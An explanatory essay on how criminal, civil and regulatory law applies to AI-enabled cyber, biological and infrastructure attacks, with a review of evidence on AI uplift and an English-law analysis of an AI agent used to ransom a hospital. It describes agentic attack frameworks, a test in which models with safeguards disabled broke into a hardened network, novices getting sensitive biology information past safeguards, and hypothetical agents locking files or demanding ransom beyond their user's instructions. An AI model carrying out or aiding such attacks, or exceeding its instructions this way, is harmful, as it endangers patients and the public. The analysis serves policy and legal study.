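# How general law deals with AI-enabled biological, cyber and infrastructure attacks where there is no AI-specific law

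## Which countries have no AI-specific law, and what law applies there instead?

A few governments have passed laws aimed specifically at artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which bans some uses of AI and imposes detailed duties for others. Many countries have no comparable law. If someone there uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, prepare the release of a disease or cut off a town's water, the authorities must rely on general law, which applies whatever tool the offender used. It includes statutes on computer misuse, weapons and terrorism, the rules on negligence, and security rules for power and water companies. Legislatures wrote most of it without AI in mind. This matters more for stopping an attack, or for deciding what the company that built the model should have done, than for punishing the attacker.

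### What "no AI-specific law" means

AI-specific law is binding legislation whose duties apply because a system is AI. For the attacks covered here, the most important duties are those on developers, the organisations that train a model and decide whether and how to release it. These duties matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A jurisdiction therefore has no AI-specific law if no legislation in force places AI-specific duties on developers, even if it has voluntary standards, bills or ministers' promises.

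A country can meet that definition and still have plenty of law with AI in it. Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, compared 14 jurisdictions in July 2026. Four had adopted or proposed comprehensive AI legislation, and five more had binding AI rules of some sort, through amendments to older laws or through secondary legislation. Four relied on voluntary schemes alone, Singapore among them. The United States had no comprehensive federal law but a growing number of state ones. (The count of four "comprehensive" jurisdictions mixes laws with proposals, so it overstates how much was in force.)

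Even the countries with the least AI-specific law usually have some rules on AI. In the 2024 edition of its AI Tracker, the law firm White & Case found no law in Singapore that directly regulated AI, but it noted compliance requirements for AI in health and transport. Such requirements concern the safety of medical devices and vehicles, so they give no one legal power over a developer whose chatbot helped someone write malicious code.

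Other countries have binding AI rules, but on other subjects, most often deepfakes. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running record of AI activity in 68 countries, includes a Colombian law of July 2025 that raised the penalties for identity fraud committed with AI. In the UK, it has been an offence since February 2026 to create, or ask someone to create, a purported intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires many organisations to disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of personal information in automated decisions. A survey that counts "AI laws" will include these rules, but none of them applies to an attack on a power grid.

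In the United States, a frontier AI developer can owe AI-specific duties under state law but none under federal law. *AI Regulation* (Massey and Ferrier, 2026), a comparison written for New Zealand businesses, describes a federal government that relies on existing law and a patchwork of states that have passed their own AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act puts safety, security and transparency duties on developers of the largest models. Colorado has a new act on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US Department of Justice has joined a court challenge by the AI company xAI to Colorado's earlier and broader law, the first time the federal government has tried to have a state AI law struck down.

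The EU's act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a New Zealand firm with European customers may have AI-specific duties even though New Zealand has created none. The large American developers whose models people in New Zealand use may have such duties too. New Zealanders may get some benefit from precautions that the EU or California required, but their own government did not set those precautions and has no power to enforce them.

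### The position at the end of 2026

Of the countries considered here, the UK has come closest to adopting an AI-specific law. In the King's Speech of 2024, the government announced that it would legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but according to CMS it had still published no formal proposal by spring 2026. On 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services, could also deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks" (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). "We will legislate wherever necessary," he added in a Cabinet Office press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A government amendment followed a week later.

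Sources disagree about how much that amendment would do. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest power to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to come. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to the clause, reads it much more broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the Bill, and ministers could then inspect the developer, order it to test its models and punish it for refusing. If Smith is right, a law about power stations and hospitals would also apply to AI developers. On either reading, much depends on the secondary legislation.

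When asked about a frontier AI law on 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both the idea and any legal duty to have models independently tested before release, saying Britain might lose access to them (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). His remarks are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the October clause. For now, the UK has no AI-specific law.

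| Jurisdiction | Binding duties on developers of powerful models | Other AI rules, and moves towards them | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None in force | Deepfake offences; AI amendment to the cyber security Bill, October 2026 | Constantin, December 2026; Telecompaper, on the October amendment |
| Australia | None | Disclosure of some automated decisions, from 10 December 2026 | Massey and Ferrier, July 2026 |
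| India | None recorded | National frameworks; initiatives in finance and health | White & Case, 2024 |
| Singapore | None | Voluntary AI schemes; requirements in health and transport | Cullen International, July 2026; White & Case, 2024 |
| New Zealand | None | Guidance for regulators; Law Commission review of automated decisions | Massey and Ferrier, July 2026 |
| Canada | None; a proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025 | Bill C-34 (June 2026) would put safety duties on AI chatbot services | Massey and Ferrier, July 2026 |
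| US (federal) | None | State laws, including California's on frontier developers | Massey and Ferrier, July 2026 |

Some entries are less reliable than others. India's relies on a 2024 survey, and India may well have added rules since then on subjects such as deepfakes. Most of the others date from July and may also be out of date, because this field changes quickly.

Australia considered AI-specific rules before its National AI Plan of December 2025 confirmed that it would rely on existing law, targeted reforms and voluntary standards. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was last updated in January 2026. It lists a voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails", a government paper on making guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings, and a parliamentary committee's call in November 2024 for a dedicated law with an independent AI regulator.

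### Four bodies of law that apply instead

Where there is no AI-specific law, four kinds of general law apply: criminal offences, controls on dangerous materials, security duties on operators, and civil liability. They bind different people, and only some of them take effect before anyone is harmed.

Criminal law applies to everyone, but it operates mainly after a crime, when police investigate and courts punish. Attempting a serious crime or agreeing with others to commit one is usually also a crime, and some countries punish preparation for terrorism. Police can therefore arrest plotters before they act, but learning of the plot in time is difficult. Criminal law gives a model's developer no general duty to watch for plots or to make the model less useful to plotters.

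Controls on dangerous materials bind the people who hold, sell or move them, such as laboratories, chemical suppliers and exporters. They aim to prevent misuse through licences, inspections, locked storage and limits on who may buy. They work well when an attacker needs a particular physical item that few people supply. But they do not, by themselves, restrict the advice a chatbot can give on how to make or use a controlled substance.

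The security duties fall on operators, the organisations that run essential services. In the UK the main source is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services, according to a government speaker's remarks published by Westminster Brief. Operators must reduce the risk to their systems before an attack (a preventive duty) and can be penalised if they do not. Any AI in their IT systems must also comply, according to CMS. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the regulations to managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT), data centres and designated critical suppliers, according to Shelby (2026) in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Smith thinks AI developers might count as designated critical suppliers.

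Civil liability allows someone who has suffered a loss to sue for compensation. It applies to anyone who owes another person a duty to take reasonable care and, separately, to producers of defective products, in the UK through the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It operates after harm, though the prospect of paying compensation may make a company more careful beforehand. That happens only if the company thinks a claim could succeed, which is far from clear for insecure software. Britain has for years relied on voluntary codes to get software vendors to improve their security. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reported that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The promise, one bullet point in a 166-page document, is the first formal commitment by a British government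 to look at the question. It came a year after a hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion.

None of these bodies of law is aimed primarily at developers of general-purpose models. A developer could in principle face criminal or civil liability, but a prosecutor or claimant would have to prove more than that the developer made the model and an attacker used it.

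### How criminal responsibility works

Most crimes have a conduct element, which is what the accused did, and a mental element, which is what they intended, knew or disregarded while doing it. Someone who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's umbrella, honestly believing it is their own, has not committed theft because they were not dishonest. The required state of mind varies by crime. Intention is the most demanding, but many offences require only recklessness, which roughly means seeing a risk and taking it without good reason.

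AI changes little when a person intends the attack. Someone who tells a model to find a way into a water company's network, and then runs the code it produces, supplies both the conduct and the intention, and it is no defence that the model wrote the code. The law is harder to apply when the person who acted meant no harm, or when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human supervision) does something nobody asked it to do. Courts look for the mental element of an offence in a person or a company, and have no settled way to find it in software.

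Secondary liability is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. A man who lends his neighbour a ladder, knowing that the neighbour means to burgle a house and wanting to help, can be guilty of the burglary even if he stays at home. The shop that sold the ladder is not guilty, even if the manager knows that burglars sometimes buy ladders. Details differ between countries, but the helper generally needs some knowledge of the particular crime, and knowing that a product could be misused is not enough. At first sight, a company that offers one model to millions of people seems more like the shop than the man who lent the ladder.

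Old statutes still work against new tools when their drafting is technology-neutral, meaning that they define a wrong by what a person does or causes, whatever equipment is used. An offence of dangerous driving applies to an electric car although the legislators who created it had seen only petrol ones, but a rule against opening other people's sealed letters does not protect email. Much of the criminal law that matters for AI-enabled attacks is technology-neutral, like the driving offence. In Singapore, for example, White & Case found that penalties for the misuse of AI come from violations of non-AI legislation. Neutral wording can extend an existing prohibition to a new tool, but it does not create a duty for a kind of company that did not exist when the legislature wrote the statute.

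### Cyber, biological and infrastructure attacks

A cyberattack is unauthorised access to computers or data, or interference with them. A biological attack is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to harm people, animals or crops. An infrastructure attack is the deliberate disruption of a service the public depends on, such as electricity, water, hospitals or transport.

These categories overlap because a cyberattack is defined by its method, a biological attack by its weapon and an infrastructure attack by its target. Someone who shuts down a pumping station through its control software commits both a cyberattack and an infrastructure attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats this as a central case. When the government set out its plans for the new Bill, the NCSC's director of national resilience described a growing cyber threat to "water, power and healthcare".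 But if someone disables a substation with a rifle, computer misuse law would not apply. A biological attack can also overlap with the others, for example if an attacker contaminates a reservoir or breaks into a laboratory's network to steal data on a pathogen.

Because these laws overlap, a prosecutor in the pumping station case may be able to choose between a computer offence, a terrorism offence and a property damage offence, each with its own mental element and maximum sentence. The water company was the victim, but it may also have breached its own security duties.

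## How much does AI now help people carry out such attacks?

By December 2026 AI was clearly helping people carry out cyberattacks. The evidence on biological attacks is mixed. Models answer hard questions about viruses better than most specialists, but in the largest laboratory trial of its kind they did not help beginners finish the work. There is the least evidence about attacks that alter a physical process, such as the pressure in a water main.

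Lawmakers need to know the uplift, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI compared with other available tools, such as a search engine. Only studies that compare people with and without access to a model measure uplift directly. Tests of models show what a model can do by itself. Records of real attacks show what happened, but rarely what the attacker could have done without AI.

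### Cyberattacks

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Large software suppliers were by then fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC went further and said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is compatible with what the experts said, because the attackers were using old and familiar weaknesses.

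In the AI-driven attacks described in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attacker runs an "agentic offensive framework", software that gives an AI model hacking tools and lets it work through an attack step by step. These frameworks began as tools for red teaming, in which an organisation has people break into its own systems to find weaknesses. Attackers pair them with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can run because their parameters are public, or with models accessed through illegal resellers.

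The NCSC found that these frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than a human attacker without them, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. They offer only techniques that a typical attacker could already get. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The frameworks therefore help mostly with speed and cost. That can still be enough for a break-in, since a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". The size of the rise is less clear, because "marked" is the judgement of people who handle incidents and Martin reports no count to support it.

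The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December 2026. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, and that the FBI counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure. The warning's main example is ARTEX, an open-source framework that appeared in July as a tool for testing defences and that attackers were misusing within weeks. The FBI describes a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), but people still pick the targets and supervise the work, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary for security staff.

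The FBI named no victims, gave no number of incidents and announced no arrests. Its warning is good evidence that such attacks are happening, but it gives little indication of how common they are. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was also vague that week, saying it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Japan has published better numbers, though they cover breaches of every kind. Companies there must report a leak of personal information to a national commission within three to five days of discovering it. The commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous financial year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).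 The daily average therefore rose from about 10 reports in September to about 52 in early October. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher. But one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, so the 830 reports may represent fewer attacks.

Nobody has established how many of those attacks used AI. Nippon.com reports only that many "are thought" to have involved it. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said attackers may have used AI to study their targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Such a sudden jump is consistent with the spread of a new tool, but also with a breach at one or two large suppliers.

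The same uncertainty exists outside Japan. The security company Sophos reports in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that in many incidents AI leaves no trace in the data defenders collect. In one unusual case, Sophos could prove that AI had been used only because the attacker's development tools were still on a device its staff could examine. The company infers that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any vendor can prove. This inference is reasonable, although Sophos sells security products and so has a commercial interest in it.

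Companies that run AI models can see how attackers use them in ways that defenders cannot. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an analysis of accounts that had misused them for cyberattacks. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the 832 accounts had used AI to write malicious software, and 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. These figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, so they do not measure how many attackers use AI. A careful attacker may also choose a model whose maker cannot monitor how it is used.

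Anthropic's analysis also covers an espionage campaign that the company disrupted in November 2025 and gave the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic expects the most dangerous attackers to stand out increasingly for the software they build around a model to let it chain the stages of an attack together by itself. ARTEX and similar frameworks provide such software ready-made.

The strongest models can do more than the attackers of autumn 2026 seem to have needed. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, a model's first success against a small, weakly defended network was a notable result. Zero Energy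 has much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details for the target systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the company's research systems but gave no advice on how to do so. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

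Real attackers would face obstacles that the models did not. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a skilled person steering the model, or a bigger budget, might improve on these results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the results are strong evidence of capability but only indirect evidence of uplift. Even so, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post of the same date, says that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

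### Biological attacks

Much of the concern about biology goes back to a 2025 result on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. The leading model, which the evaluation organisation METR (2026) identifies as OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), gives the scores as 43.8% for the model and 22.1% for the virologists, so the model still got most of the questions wrong.

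Answering such questions differs from laboratory work in several ways. An expert wrote each question, so it already contains the relevant facts in the right terms. A beginner at the bench may not know which facts matter, what to ask, or whether the answer is wrong. Much laboratory skill is also tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. And a long procedure fails if any one stage fails. Someone with a 60% chance of success at each of five independent stages would complete all five only about 8% of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between test scores and laboratory performance as understudied, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for governments, among other sources.

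AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult tasks of this kind from eight tests. None of the tasks required making anything, though some took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and on three of those the novices with AI beat experts without it. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not getting as much from them as they could have. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

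In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in a laboratory, the participants attempted tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had no teacher or written procedures, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

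Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through each procedure. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

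This trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial also made the job easier than in real life, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

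The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the trial today. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the beginners back. It also found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026, so part of the explanation for the trial's result no longer applies.

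In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt that inexperience was ever much of a safeguard, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' data partly support this view. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, a skill traditionally learned from a mentor. But about 94% of all participants did not complete the core tasks, even though these were simplified versions of the real work.

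Other trials are smaller, and their results vary with the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An OpenAI trial from 2024 with 100 participants found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. Two laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, were too small to show much. In a trial of two of Anthropic's 2025 models, participants scored 2.53 times as high with the stronger model and 1.70 times as high with the weaker one.

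More recently, the developer Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its own new model or a rival's. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift. It also says the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. A trial that small cannot show that uplift is absent. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

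Automation may make manual skill matter less. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software, leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts, and one model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also include a laboratory workflow, but only in simulation and with harmless organisms. However, AISI found that models had improved at biology questions but struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

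Nearly all these trials recruited beginners, but people with some training may be a greater concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The clearest recorded case of suspected misuse also involves trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). This is the company's own account, and work that "could support" weapons development is still far from an attack.

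### Infrastructure: office networks and physical processes

A water company has an office network for email, bills and customer records. It also has control systems, known as operational technology, that open valves and run pumps. Someone who breaks into the office network can steal data or demand a ransom. To change what comes out of the tap, the attacker would usually also have to reach the control systems and understand that particular plant. But losing data can disrupt physical services too. A hospital that loses its patient records may have to cancel surgery even though all its equipment works.

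Attacks on office networks are well documented. The FBI lists energy and healthcare among the sectors in which attackers have used ARTEX since August, according to Skinner. The FBI describes activity ranging from reconnaissance to data theft. Monitum OT's briefing for industrial sites, *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), interprets this as a threat that typically begins in office systems and can extend to the remote connections into a plant.

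There is much less public evidence of AI-enabled attacks that alter a physical process. The FBI's notice describes none, according to Skinner and Monitum OT. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because the FBI named no victims and an operator might not announce such an attack. Such attacks also don't require AI. Hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine in 2015, before today's models existed. Zero Energy simulated a company's Windows network and did not test whether a model could disrupt a power station. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

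### What this changes for the law

AI can increase the number of people who can carry out a successful attack. This has already begun in computing, mainly because software can now make up for an attacker's lack of patience and thoroughness. In biology, the evidence gives more reason to worry about people with some training than about complete beginners. Safeguards that rely on expertise being scarce, such as vetting laboratory staff, protect the public less if outsiders can acquire the same skills.

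The speed of an attack affects any law that depends on someone having time to react. Sophos describes a flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of a working demonstration being published. Whether or not AI played a part in that case, a law that allowed a week to install the fix would not have helped. Japan's deadline of three to five days for reporting a breach is strict by ordinary standards, yet GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to get through Zero Energy. A report made within that deadline will seldom come in time to help the first victim, though it may warn later ones.

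NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it. Greater scale means that one person can attack many organisations at once, for little money. Police and prosecutors cannot expand their work at the same rate, because they must prove each case against a particular defendant. Preventive duties on operators therefore become more important, especially at cloud providers, where one failure can affect many customers.

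Finally, a company that runs a model on its own computers can close a user's account, as Anthropic did with the scientists, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. ARTEX, which is attack software rather than a model, continued to spread after it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026. ThreatRoundup reports that a count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and 24 November found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Even so, a court or regulator that ordered the withdrawal of such a tool, or of an open-weight model, would be acting after copies had spread.

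## What crimes does a person commit by using AI in a cyberattack?

A person who directs an AI model to break into a computer usually commits the same crimes as someone who types the commands by hand. The law is weaker when one person plans an attack with no human accomplice, and when an AI agent does more damage than its user asked for. The biggest difficulty is identifying the attacker and obtaining evidence, which is often in another country.

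Suppose a man in England rents an AI agent that runs on servers abroad. He tells it to get into an English hospital's network, copy the patient records, lock the hospital's files and demand £2 million to unlock them. The agent finds a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, carries out the attack and writes the ransom note. The hospital cancels operations and sends ambulances elsewhere.

### The hospital attack in English law

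The main statute is the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Its basic offence is unauthorised access (section 1). The prosecution must prove that the man caused a computer to perform a function, that he intended to secure access to a program or data, that the access was unauthorised, and that he knew this. The computer can be any computer, so he meets the conduct element as soon as his instruction sets the agent running, even if the agent never gains access. Access is unauthorised if he has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who does. A hospital manager can confirm in a short statement that he had neither. His instruction is the best evidence of intent, and the ransom demand shows he knew the hospital had not consented.

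Section 2 covers unauthorised access with intent to commit a more serious crime, broadly one for which an adult with no previous convictions could receive five years in prison. Blackmail qualifies because it carries up to 14 years. The Theft Act 1968 defines it as making an unwarranted demand with menaces for gain. Once the note arrives, prosecutors can charge blackmail itself. Section 2 is more useful if police stop the attack earlier, because the man is guilty even if he planned to make the demand later or could never have succeeded.

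Section 3 applies when the agent locks the files. It covers an unauthorised act if the accused knows the act is unauthorised and either intends it to impair a computer or hinder access to data, or is reckless about whether it will. Temporary impairment counts, so it is no defence that the hospital would have recovered its files after paying.

The UK Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 for the most serious cases. The unauthorised act must cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of health services, transport, communications, or supplies of water, energy, food or money. The accused must have intended serious damage or been reckless about causing it.

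Under section 3ZA, the act need not be the only or main cause of the damage. This matters in hospitals, where patients are already ill and harm often has several causes. After a ransomware attack on a London pathology provider in 2024, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust found that a long wait for a blood test had been one of several factors in a patient's death.

The maximum sentence is normally 14 years, but it rises to life if the act caused, or created a significant risk of, serious damage to national security or serious damage through death, illness or injury. From the section's wording, it seems enough that the man was reckless about serious disruption to health services. The higher maximum then depends on what his act caused or risked, whether or not he thought a patient might die.

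| Offence | Facts that prove the conduct | Facts that prove the mental element | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (section 1) | He set the agent running; the hospital had not consented | He told it to enter the network and knew he had no permission | 2 years |
| Access with intent to commit a further offence (section 2) | The same | He also planned to demand a ransom | 5 years |
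| Impairment (section 3) | The agent locked the files on his instruction | He wanted the hospital to lose access | 10 years |
| Serious damage (section 3ZA) | The hospital cancelled operations and diverted ambulances | He knew that locking its files could seriously disrupt care | 14 years, or life |
| Blackmail (Theft Act 1968) | The agent sent the ransom note for him | He wanted the money | 14 years |

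The location of the agent makes no difference. An English court needs only a "significant link" with England, and the man was there when he gave the instruction, which is enough. The hospital's computers were also there, which would be enough on its own, so a foreigner who launched the same attack from abroad would commit the same offences.

### When the agent chooses the target or the method

Suppose instead that the man tells the agent to find any organisation with weak security and extort money from it, and the agent picks the hospital. His liability for access and impairment is the same, because the 1990 Act does not require his intention to relate to any particular computer, program or data. This rule applies as well to AI agents as it does to viruses, whose makers seldom know whose machines they will infect.

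The choice of target matters more under section 3ZA, where the prosecution may have to rely on recklessness. Since the House of Lords' decision in *R v G* (2003), recklessness has generally required that the defendant himself saw the risk, not just that a reasonable person would have. The man might say he expected the agent to choose a law firm. Prosecutors would reply that anyone who sends an agent after "any organisation" knows that hospitals are organisations with weak security and urgent reasons to pay. This is a good argument, but the jury must be sure that he saw the risk himself.

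If the agent chooses only the method, the man's criminal liability is usually the same. Under sections 3 and 3ZA, doing an act includes causing an act to be done, so he is equally guilty whether the agent uses a stolen password or a software flaw.

If the attacker told the AI agent only to copy the records and it locked the files as well, he is harder to convict of impairment. He is still guilty of unauthorised access. For impairment, the prosecution must show that he caused the locking and was at least reckless about it. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a person does not normally cause what another adult freely chooses to do. An AI agent is not a person, so this rule probably would not protect him, but English courts have not settled the point. Prosecutors would look for evidence of recklessness in his dealings with the agent, such as whether he had seen it lock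 files in an earlier attack, or had read its progress reports and let it carry on.

Blackmail also requires intention. If the agent sent a ransom demand that the user had neither requested nor foreseen, he lacked that intention when the agent sent it. If he then told the agent to press for payment, he would be making a demand of his own. The position is different when a user asks for something entirely lawful and the agent breaks into a network unprompted, because nobody intended any offence.

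AI also affects the law on planning. When two people agree to carry out a ransomware attack, they commit conspiracy at once, before touching a computer. A man who makes the same plan with an AI model commits no conspiracy, because the offence requires an agreement with another person. Nor has he attempted the crime until he does something "more than merely preparatory", and asking a model which software a hospital uses probably falls short of that. Prosecutors could turn to section 3A, which makes it an offence to obtain a program or data intending to use it for computer misuse. Attack code written by a model would count, but the maximum is two years. (Supplying such tools is also an offence under section 3A, which is relevant to developers.)

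### Australia, India and the United States

The hospital attack would also be a crime in the other main jurisdictions, but the offences differ. In 2025, Australia's offences in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code depended mainly on what the attacker planned to do next, India's most serious offence depended on a terrorist or similar purpose, and US federal law set penalties largely by the harm done.

Under Part 10.7 of Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data carries up to two years in prison, and unauthorised modification of data that impairs access or reliability carries up to ten. Section 477.1 covers unauthorised access, modification or impairment with intent to commit a serious offence, and has the same maximum penalty as that offence. Someone who broke into a hospital's computers to commit blackmail in Victoria could therefore face 15 years, the state's maximum for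 blackmail. A person causes unauthorised access or impairment if their conduct "substantially contributes to" it, and giving an AI agent its instructions would almost certainly meet that test.

Part 10.7 has no equivalent of section 3ZA. A 2022 government bill would have created an offence of attacking critical infrastructure, punishable by up to 25 years in prison, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved. If an attacker disrupts a hospital without planning blackmail or another serious offence, the ten-year maximum for impairment may be the highest available under Part 10.7.

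India punishes cyber-terrorism with up to life imprisonment under section 66F of the Information Technology Act 2000. The main form of the offence covers denying access to a computer, entering it without authority or introducing malicious code, if this causes or is likely to cause death, injury, damage to property or disruption of essential services. Locking a hospital's files meets that description. But the attacker must also intend to threaten India's unity, integrity, security or sovereignty, or to "strike terror" in the people. A criminal who only wants money may intend neither. Prosecutors would then have to rely on extortion and on section 66, the ordinary computer offence, which carries up to three years in prison. The British offence is easier to prove in a ransom case because the attacker's ultimate purpose is irrelevant.

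The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes the computers in practically every hospital. Intentionally damaging one carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence if the attack causes one of several listed harms, such as impairing a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The maximum is 20 years if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, and life if he knowingly or recklessly causes death. Demanding a ransom is a separate offence with a maximum of five years. Lesser offences cover someone who breaks in intentionally and then causes damage, whether recklessly or not. An attacker whose AI agent locked files contrary to his instructions would therefore find it harder to escape all liability for the damage than in England.

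### Finding the attacker and getting the evidence

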